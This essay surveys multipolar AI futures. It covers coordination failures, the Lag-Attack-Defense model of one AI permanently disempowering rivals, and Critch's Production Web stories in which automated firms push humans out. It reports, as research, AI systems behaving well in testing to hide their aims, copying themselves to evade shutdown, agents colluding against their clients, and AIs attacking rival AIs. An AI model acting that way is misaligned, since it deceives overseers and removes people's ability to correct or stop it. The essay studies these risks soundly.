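# Futures with many powerful AI systems and no one representing humans

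## What is a world of many powerful AIs in which nobody speaks for humans?

Some work on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence considers a future in which many advanced AI systems run firms, negotiate contracts, manage infrastructure and compete with one another, while people no longer have an effective part in the decisions. This future does not require a ruling AI or a hostile one. Discussions of long-term AI risk more often centre on a single system that becomes far more capable than everyone around it, escapes its makers' control and takes over.

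An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its own, for example by running software, sending messages or buying things. A chatbot that answers one question barely qualifies, but the same model qualifies if it is given a budget, an email account and the job of finding a cheaper supplier. The boundary is blurry, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. This survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, reserves "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems and uses *principal* for whoever an agent acts for.

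The agents that matter for the long-term question are more capable than a purchasing bot. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people.

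A future is *unipolar* if it is shaped by one dominant AI system, or one group that controls that system, and *multipolar* if it is shaped by several powerful AI systems, none of which dominates the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made these terms standard in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines a multipolar scenario only as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. This broad definition includes a world in which AI agents work for a hundred quarrelling governments that remain firmly in charge.

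*Alignment* is how far an AI system does what a given person or group wants. It comes in degrees. Carlsmith, for instance, distinguishes a system that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input from one that does not do so on the inputs it actually receives, and expects the first to be very difficult to build. Alignment is also always with a particular person or group. A purchasing agent that pushes a small supplier's prices as low as possible may be perfectly aligned with the retailer that runs it without benefiting the supplier.

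### Four ways to have a say

Here, a *human representative* is a person, institution or AI that takes part in decisions with both the authority and the ability to advance human interests. Ability is what tends to be missing, because people can keep formal authority long after it has stopped having any effect.

People can keep the right to vote and a working legislature but have little power over how they are governed. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised universal suffrage, a secret ballot and freedom of speech, but voters then found only one name on the ballot. Advanced AI could create a similar gap between formal rights and actual power without a dictator or fraud. For example, a parliament might still pass laws, but AI systems would draft bills that no member could check, and the markets it regulates would change course several times between committee meetings. *Patterns and problems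 in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a research post from the AI developer Anthropic, makes the general point that people designed current institutions for people, on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

People could also own AI-run firms without controlling them. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went public in 2017, it sold shares without votes, so the buyers owned part of the company but had no say in its decisions. The owner of an AI-run firm could hold every vote and still have little say if she cannot follow what the firm is doing and any order to slow down would lose customers to a rival. She might still get very rich, which is worth having, without deciding what the firm does.

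People also have influence because they can refuse to cooperate or switch things off. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so once machines do the work, people may keep the legal right to strike but lose the leverage it gave them. Shutting down an AI system ranges from trivial to nearly impossible. Carlsmith's easy case is a laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, and his hard case is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence as another obstacle to shutdown, one that may remain even when the off switch works. A town whose water, power and hospitals all run on the system cannot turn it off without losing those services.

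That leaves an AI delegate that bargains for people at the speed of the other AIs. It could be loyal but outmatched, or it could only look loyal. Carlsmith argues that a strategically aware system has a reason to behave well in testing if deployment would further its aims, whatever those aims are, which makes good test results weaker evidence than they appear.

Handing work to machines does not by itself establish disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Their list suggests a decent practical test: whether people could reverse the arrangement if they wanted to, and what they would have to give up to try.

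### Why the number of AIs is not the main thing

Carlsmith describes the risk as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many: "what matters is whether *humans* have been left out". He therefore finds it too narrow to assume, as some writing on AI risk does, that the central threat is one misaligned agent that comes to dominate the world. He compares humans in such a future to chimpanzees today. No single human or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say as countries, companies and churches compete, trade and go to war with one another.

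The comparison illustrates that one point well but should not be used to argue for much more. Carlsmith is wary of a related argument, that humans should fear building smarter machines as chimpanzees ought to have feared building humans. He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI.

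Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and those systems also drive and control most scientific, technological and economic growth. In April 2021, he roughly estimated a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised this to over 10%. The estimate includes catastrophes caused by a single AI as well as those caused by many.

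The points above concern what should count as a bad outcome, but the number of AIs may still affect how likely such an outcome is. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales points out that humans in a multipolar world might ally with some systems against others, which would make it riskier for any one system to seize power by force.

### Extinction, irrelevance, and rule by a few

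Being left out could end in several ways, and an argument for one is often no argument for another.

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a claim of extinction needs a detailed explanation, because people live in many places and under many conditions, and even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically reach them all. Humans can also survive but lose their influence without any disaster, as authority passes to AI systems and people become less able in practice to act on the big questions, until they have no realistic way to regain that influence. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as a permanent endpoint even if humans prosper materially. They also list an irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people survive but can never rebuild. *Disempowerment* is the general term for humans lastingly losing the ability to influence the decisions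 that shape their future, whether or not they survive or are well off.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over where civilisation goes. These can occur separately. For example, a population with good housing, interesting hobbies and no influence over the future would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales also links disenfranchisement to extinction, because many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

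In a third outcome, a small group of people uses obedient AIs to take power from everyone else. Alignment has not failed in this case, because the AIs do exactly what their principals want. Nor is it disenfranchisement under Bales's definition, since the whims of even a single human dictator count as human influence on civilisation. That distinction would make no practical difference to the other eight billion people, who would still be disempowered in the general sense.

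Bales is fairly sceptical about the extreme versions. Radical disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, the case for expecting such systems is speculative, and Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. But most of that analysis concerns AIs that seek power on a grand scale. In a footnote, Bales allows that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to, but sets the possibility aside as too complex to treat there. Much of the worry about multipolar futures concerns this possibility.

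### How everyone can choose a result nobody wants

This is possible because of *coordination failure*, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. In an invented example, two brokerage firms, A and B, both use AI agents to trade. Each must decide whether to have a person approve every large trade or let the agents trade alone. The numbers are yearly profits in millions, with A's first.

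| | B keeps human approval | B lets its agents trade alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A lets its agents trade alone** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps human approval, A earns 3 by keeping it too and 4 by dropping it, because A's faster agents take B's business. If B drops approval, A earns 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A therefore earns more by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it, and each earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned if both had kept it. Neither has a speed advantage any more, and both lose money on mistakes that a person would have caught.

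Neither firm has reason to believe the other's promise to keep human approval, because each knows the other would gain by breaking it. This is a *commitment problem*: a deal fails because one side cannot make its promise believable. A fine could work. Suppose any firm that drops approval must pay 2 million. If B keeps approval, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 2 by dropping it. If B drops approval, A gets 0 by keeping it and minus 1 by dropping it. Keeping approval is now better for A in both cases. But the fine requires an authority that can see and understand what both firms are doing, and that has power over both.

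Every AI in this example obeys its owner, so better obedience would not help. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. The numbers in the table also cover only the two firms. If unsupervised trading endangers savers elsewhere, the table omits that danger, and the firms would leave it out of their decisions too.

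Still, whether real markets look like this table is an empirical question. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which each competitor takes more risk because the others do, but he also notes that drug companies compete hard and gain from being first without a general race to the bottom on drug safety. This may be because regulation, legal liability and market forces have kept minimum safety standards high enough.

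### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

*Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In the survey's simulation, one driving model had learned to yield to the right for an ambulance and another to the left, and together they blocked it in 31 of 40 runs.

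*Conflict*, in the survey's broad sense, happens when agents with partly different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Wars and lawsuits are examples, as is the case of the two brokers. The survey gives the example of simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

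*Collusion* is cooperation that harms those outside the arrangement, such as price fixing. In the German retail petrol market, for example, pricing algorithms learned to keep margins high at motorists' expense.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may make them worse.

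AI agents could coordinate successfully with each other and still leave out people who have no representative. The usual measure of success is the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and it depends entirely on whose gains and losses are counted. If only the AI agents are counted, they could reach the frontier by avoiding every wasteful fight among themselves and dividing the world between them, with no share for humans because no one had asked for one.

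### Earlier pictures of such a world

Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes. In his scenario, digital minds that anyone can copy cheaply drive wages down to the cost of running them, humans live on whatever capital they own, and one power may later take over anyway. The economist Robin Hanson worked out one version in great detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), where the workers are scans of human brains running as software. They copy themselves in huge numbers and compete for jobs, while ordinary humans live off their investments at the edge of an economy much too fast for them.

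Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagined an economy without even human-like workers. In his 2016 thought experiment, the "ascended economy", algorithms run the companies, own the shares and buy the products, and the economy keeps growing with no people involved. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a scenario closer to the present. Societies use AI to pursue what they can measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, and slowly lose the ability to steer towards what they care about. Meanwhile, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and a shock that makes many of them fail at once could permanently remove human control.

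More recent related scenarios include Andrew Critch's Production Web, in which automated firms outcompete any firm that waits for people, and *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence in small steps as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

These writers disagree about nearly everything else, including whether such a world would be bad. Hanson is much less worried about the world he describes than Christiano is about his.

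### AI agents at the end of 2026

AI agents that can carry out a long task on their own exist now, but they did not when most of these scenarios appeared. The evaluation organisation METR measures them by the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model can finish in about half of its attempts. In March 2025 that was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's tests consist mostly of software tasks. Everyday work is messier, and the technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it shows more modest abilities. According to Naam, the task lengths that people extrapolate from METR's data at an 80% success rate are 33 times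 longer than what OpenAI sees on its own internal work, and 41 times longer than what Google sees.

Agents also already work in large teams. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced this result with general tools and a shared database. The announcement of the models involved, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that this took 30 hours.

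Forecasters have accordingly moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They think that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will likely bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather have them alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their largest single piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They published in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors. Naam's objection is a good reason not to equate hours of benchmark tasks with hours of office work, but it applies less directly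 to an estimate of one company's research speed.

The institutions around these agents have changed much less. Anthropic expects some to become a mix of people and AI, and others to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. It thinks interactions between agents could outnumber all those involving a person before anyone understands what makes interactions between agents go well.

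## Would there be many powerful AIs or only one?

The main reason to expect only one powerful AI is that an AI far enough ahead of the rest could stop them from ever catching up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate everyone else.

Bostrom compares the length of the *takeoff*, the AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the time separating the leading project from the next one. In past technology races that gap was often between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project a few months behind will not have started its own takeoff by the time the leader finishes. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably be partway through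 at once. For anything in between, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

For one AI to take over, the leader also has to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom expects an AI to be less inhibited, because much of what restrains a government, such as voters, internal rivals and a dislike of taking risks, might not restrain an AI. Whether an AI would use its lead depends on what it wants, which we can't infer from the size of the lead.

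### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tried to make the argument exact in a draft paper. They ask how likely a single winner is, given that at least one AI exists that plans strategically and seeks power. (They hope for several AIs, partly because some might be on humanity's side.) Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has a leader, a laggard and four lengths of time:

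- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the laggard's takeoff begins than the leader's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

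An attack here is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place. The simplest version of the model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue its other goals, and the laggard can only defend or pursue its other goals.
2. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the laggard defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
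5. An attack succeeds if the laggard has not finished its defence, and otherwise fails.
6. There is only one round.
7. Neither AI knows what the other has chosen when it makes its own choice.
8. The two cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

Start the clock when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader's attack arrives at TT + AT. The laggard starts later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

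TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

The leader therefore has an advantage even where defending is quicker than attacking. If an attack takes ten days, a defence takes eight and the laggard is three days behind, the laggard needs eleven days to defend itself, one more than the leader needs to attack.

Takeoff time drops out, even though Bostrom's argument relies heavily on it, because a laggard that begins its takeoff six weeks late also finishes six weeks late, whether takeoff lasts a month or a decade. This result assumes that both AIs take equally long. A laggard might finish faster by copying what the leader had to invent, or more slowly, perhaps because its makers accepted extra constraints to keep it aligned. The two takeoff times then no longer cancel, and a long takeoff leaves more room for the difference to matter. I think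 Bostrom's intuition that takeoff time matters still holds in that case.

Nobody knows the actual times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to their order. In their example, someone is confident that the lag would last months and that attack and defence would each take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. That person might assign the following probabilities.

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
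|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The leader must win if either the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. The four rows where this is true add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader can also win when the attack takes longest. For example, a ten-day attack still finishes before a six-day lag followed by a five-day defence. The two rows where the lag is longest contribute 0.90 of the 0.92, so the result depends almost entirely on believing that the lag is months and the attack is days.

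### Which inputs matter

With a full probability distribution for each time, the model gives a single probability instead of a lower bound. Suppose the three times are independent and normally distributed, with means of 15 days for the lag, 30 for the attack and 12 for the defence, and a standard deviation of 3 days for each. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. This quantity has a mean of 15 + 12 − 30 = −3 and, because variances add, a standard deviation of the square root of 9 + 9 + 9, or about 5.2. Zero is therefore 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, which gives about a 28% chance of a single winner.

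The chance is sensitive to small changes in these times. Six more days of lag, six more days of defence or six fewer days of attack would each raise it from 28% to 72%. Greater uncertainty about the times moves the chance towards 50%. With standard deviations of 10 days instead of 3, the 28% becomes 43%.

Slowing down both AIs can help the laggard, because attack and defence take longer while the lag between the two AIs stays the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the case of an attack that takes 100 units of time, a defence that takes 50 and a lag of 51. The leader wins by one unit, since the laggard's defence is not ready until 101. If both AIs have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units but lag and defence together take only 126, and the laggard survives. If AIs instead get faster at both attacking and defending while the gap between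 their developers stays the same, the lag matters more, which favours the leader.

A provisional argument that attacks would be quicker than defences is based on computer security. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, so the attack will probably succeed. With enough resources, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, so the advantage may shift to defence as both sides' resources grow.

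A recent experiment illustrates how slow defence can be even when the defender already knows about the flaw. Software makers often publish a fix before it reaches users' machines. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that researchers at Epoch AI had an AI model, GLM 5.3, work backwards from such fixes to attacks on the Firefox browser. It broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each with no human input. The same approach did not work on Chrome. Reading files off somebody's laptop also falls far short of permanently disabling a rival AI, and a well-resourced AI might patch itself much faster than Firefox users update their browsers.

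### If the AIs can choose

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go on to relax the first four assumptions. They begin by letting each AI decide whether to act, according to how much it values each outcome. If p is the leader's estimate of its chance of success, it attacks when

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

In an invented example, the leader values winning at 100, leaving the laggard alone at 40 and a failed attack at 20. It attacks if its chance of success is above 25%, so the 28% chance from the earlier example would be enough. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −200, the leader would need a chance above 80%. The authors conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as a loss of trade or a long war. Laggards will almost always defend, because they lose everything if they are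 caught without a defence.

The result changes little if either AI can attack. The laggard's attack works only if LT + AT < DT, and the laggard has no defence against the leader while it prepares.

Defence becomes more attractive when the AIs do not know who is ahead, because an AI that might be behind has less hope of winning and more reason to fear being attacked first. Adding more AIs has a similar effect, because a single winner has to beat all the others. If the leader had a 72% chance against each of four rivals, and the contests were independent, its chance of beating all four would be about 27%. It would also have to divide its resources among four attacks.

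Starting more AI projects would not necessarily make people safer, and the authors have reservations about it. More projects would shorten the lags, but they would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to detect and disable any that exist.

### What the model loses by ruling out deals

The assumption that bargaining is impossible probably matters more than any of these. Fighting destroys things, so there is usually some division of what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon identified two reasons why rational parties may fight anyway. They may have private information and a reason to bluff about it, or they may be unable to credibly commit to keeping a deal.

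Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both reasons would apply here. The laggard gains little by giving something up, because the leader can take the concession and then attack, possibly from a stronger position. But they acknowledge that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep a bargain, which would favour a world of several AIs.

If deals are possible, AT < LT + DT establishes only who would win a fight. A leader that expects to win might still accept most of the resources to avoid a war, and the laggard would survive with the rest. Two AIs that cannot beat each other might also agree to merge or to put everything under joint control, which would create a single power without an attack. The model cannot represent either outcome.

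The model also leaves out humans who might intervene, such as a government that uses the lag to shut the leader down or a developer who notices the attack being planned. The authors acknowledge that their model poorly fits a conflict between AIs and humanity, which they expect to look more like conventional war.

### General ability without a general AI

Bostrom's argument and the Lag-Attack-Defense model both assume that an individual AI system crosses a threshold. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose another possibility in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They use *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that this level of ability may first appear in a group of specialised agents, none of which has it alone.

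In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. An orchestrating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the orchestrator combines the results.

The main reason to expect such groups is cost. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough, and a market for specialists develops. Standard protocols let agents find one another and pass work along. How quickly the agents become generally capable as a group depends on how much it costs to connect them and to replace human labour with them. It could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues also think it might happen without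 an orchestrator, if agents buy skills from one another. People could be part of these groups too, hired for physical jobs or narrow expert tasks while the agents set the objectives.

If AGI emerged as a patchwork of many systems, there might be no moment when anyone could say it had arrived. There would also be no single release before which a developer could test the whole patchwork, as there is with one model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across many fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

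When they made this case in December 2025, they argued partly that individual models were still very uneven. Models have since improved a great deal. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best public models of December 2025 scored about 154. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. That gain of about 20 points compares with a gap of about 8 between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also built on Fable 5.2, a general model, rather than on a collection of specialist models.

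All this makes it more likely that one system will become powerful before the others. But the unevenness remains. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### How close the developers are

The gap between the top developers is small. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch's index at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Fable 5.2 took the lead on November 9. Hong's article soon listed OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra alongside it at the top, and the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives both models a score of 174.

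Other measures put the same companies in a slightly different order. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. The leader also varies by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found GPT-6 Astra ahead of all earlier models in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software.

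*Open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

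The size of the lag depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity, which is closer to the subject of the Lag-Attack-Defense model. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Perhaps developers of open models tune them to the public benchmarks, in which case the public figures understate the lag.

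All of these figures compare public models. Developers have better models in-house, but evidence about those is thin. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) repeats estimates from social media that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones and that Anthropic is about two months ahead of OpenAI. I would not put much weight on either estimate.

The close race at the end of 2026 is weak evidence for a future with many AIs unless attacks are slow. A gap of two or three months could be enormous in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, even though it hardly matters to a company choosing a supplier. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, with a mean lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the chance of a single winner is almost 1. But if an attack took a year, a leader 93 days ahead would win only against a laggard that needed more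 than nine months to defend itself.

Test scores are also a poor measure of lag time, which the model counts from the start of each AI's takeoff. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a two-month lead will represent more progress than it does today. But the close race does favour several AIs in one respect. When the leader changes within weeks and differs by field, no AI can be very sure that it is the leader, and in the model this uncertainty is a reason to defend.

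### What counts as one AI

There are a few leading AI developers, each with several models, and each model runs as a very large number of copies at once. The discussion so far has treated the number of AIs as easy to count, but it depends on whether we count developers, models or copies. Which of these numbers matters?

Copies of one model can work as a single agent, as the Fermat team's 1,000 members did when they worked on one task. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies may have fewer conflicting aims than the members of a human organisation, and can exchange information much faster. One coordinator could in principle deal with every copy directly, without layers of managers.

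But copies can be rivals. Suppose a supermarket and a dairy negotiate the price of milk through agents that run on the same model. The supermarket's agent is instructed to get the price down, and the dairy's to get it up. There is then only one AI if we count models, but two if we count interests. This assumes that each copy follows its client's instructions, which is less certain when copies tend to behave alike.

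Agents that have nothing in common can also act together as a single powerful AI. Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations, which pursue strategies that no individual employee chose or could carry out alone. Agents from five different developers might form such a group.

When asking who ends up in charge, it seems sensible to count systems as one AI if they pursue the same set of goals and would keep doing so under pressure. This is hard to observe from outside, and it can change. The two milk agents, for example, stop being rivals once they find a price that suits them both and cheats their clients.

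Security depends more on how many kinds of AI there are than on how many separate interests they have. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a varied population of AIs to be harder to conquer, since an attacker has to find a separate weakness in each kind. If a thousand competing firms all run their agents on one model, they have a thousand sets of interests, but a single flaw might be enough to disable all the agents. Open weights do not solve this, because although anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro and give it goals of their own choosing, the independent agents this creates all start with the same weaknesses.

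## Can competition push humans out even if each AI serves its owner?

If several powerful AIs exist and none can defeat the others, their owners will still compete. The two brokers who dropped human approval had obedient AIs, but they ended up worse off than if both had kept it. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a post by the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how something similar could happen to a whole economy. In its stories, the best known of which is the *Production Web*, humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI causes it.

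### From management software to a closed economy

In the story, a new algorithm combines language skills with planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants, which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them and even settle some quarrels. Firms in nearly every industry adopt it because those that hold back start to fall behind their competitors, and at some firms it replaces the chief executive.

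Firms that are almost fully automated negotiate faster and handle more deals at once. A small economy of such firms develops, covering materials, property, construction and utilities, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One firm develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms, who leave with very generous retirement packages. The firms can now supply one another with everything they need, forming a closed network called the production web.

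At first people have little to complain about, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Board members worry that they can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. The courts don't help much either, because antitrust (anti-monopoly) cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and prices are low.

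Eventually everyone realises that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans cannot survive.

### Different routes to the same ending

Critch calls this version 1a. In version 1b, coding assistants automate the engineers' work first, and a firm in the web later develops software that takes over management.

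In Version 1c, automation again starts with management, but human institutions resist more. Some banks automate themselves and keep the web's business. Regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how their plans will benefit society. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

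In all three versions, firms automate more and more, people lose control, and then people die. The ending is the same whichever jobs disappear first, and whether the old banks adapt or new ones replace them. Critch also wrote a much faster version, 1d, in which the firms are organisations run entirely by software. They have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and are covering the Earth with factories in the second year. They also give away houses and run news sites that make them look good, so governments are slow to object.

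*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the story with a small but important change to the firms' goals. Each firm now pursues a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which it learned by imitating human business leaders. The paper also clarifies that slow firms are at a disadvantage both because they are slow and because fast firms prefer to deal with other fast firms, so each firm that automates makes it harder for those that haven't to compete.

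Critch and Russell use fossil fuels to show how hard it can be to stop an industry that people built themselves, noting that oil companies have interfered with regulation in many countries. I think this comparison fits only part of the Production Web story. Oil companies have human owners, employees and customers who benefit from the business and defend it. At the end of the Production Web, nobody benefits, not even the shareholders, so that stage needs a separate explanation.

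### A group walking to a restaurant

Critch's explanation is that competitive pressure to produce is a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still reaches the restaurant even if different people lead and choose the route at different times. If you wanted to keep one person away, it might be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade that person to leave the group.

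A process like this usually has a *control loop*, a mechanism that brings the process back on course when it drifts, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In the restaurant example, the loop is the straggler hurrying to rejoin the others. In the Production Web, it is the loss of business when a firm is slower than its rivals.

Suppose a cement company puts people back in charge of its contracts. The automated builders it supplies won't wait two days for a signature, so they buy elsewhere. The company then either removes the people again or sells its plants to a competitor that never had people in charge of contracts. Both outcomes leave the industry as automated as before. This is why Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would be enough.

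Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept and writes as tkgilbert, argues that market roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than particular firms' choices do. He would look at whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators. He thinks antitrust enforcement against AI firms may need new grounds.

The concept explains why Critch's stories all end the same way, but their shared ending is not evidence that a real economy would end that way, because Critch wrote a strong control loop into each one. Real firms can stay inefficient for years if they are large enough or if their customers dislike the alternative. Critch accepts that some robust processes are good, and notes that industries have also competed to be safer. The drug industry that Carlsmith describes has its own control loop, in which regulators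 and courts punish firms that fall below a minimum standard.

### Why would a loyal firm abandon its shareholders?

Commenting on the post, Paul Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production. An aligned firm would also automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to have more to give its shareholders. If oxygen were running out, a loyal AI would work at least as hard on securing oxygen as on building factories. A loyal chief executive would also explain to the board what was happening.

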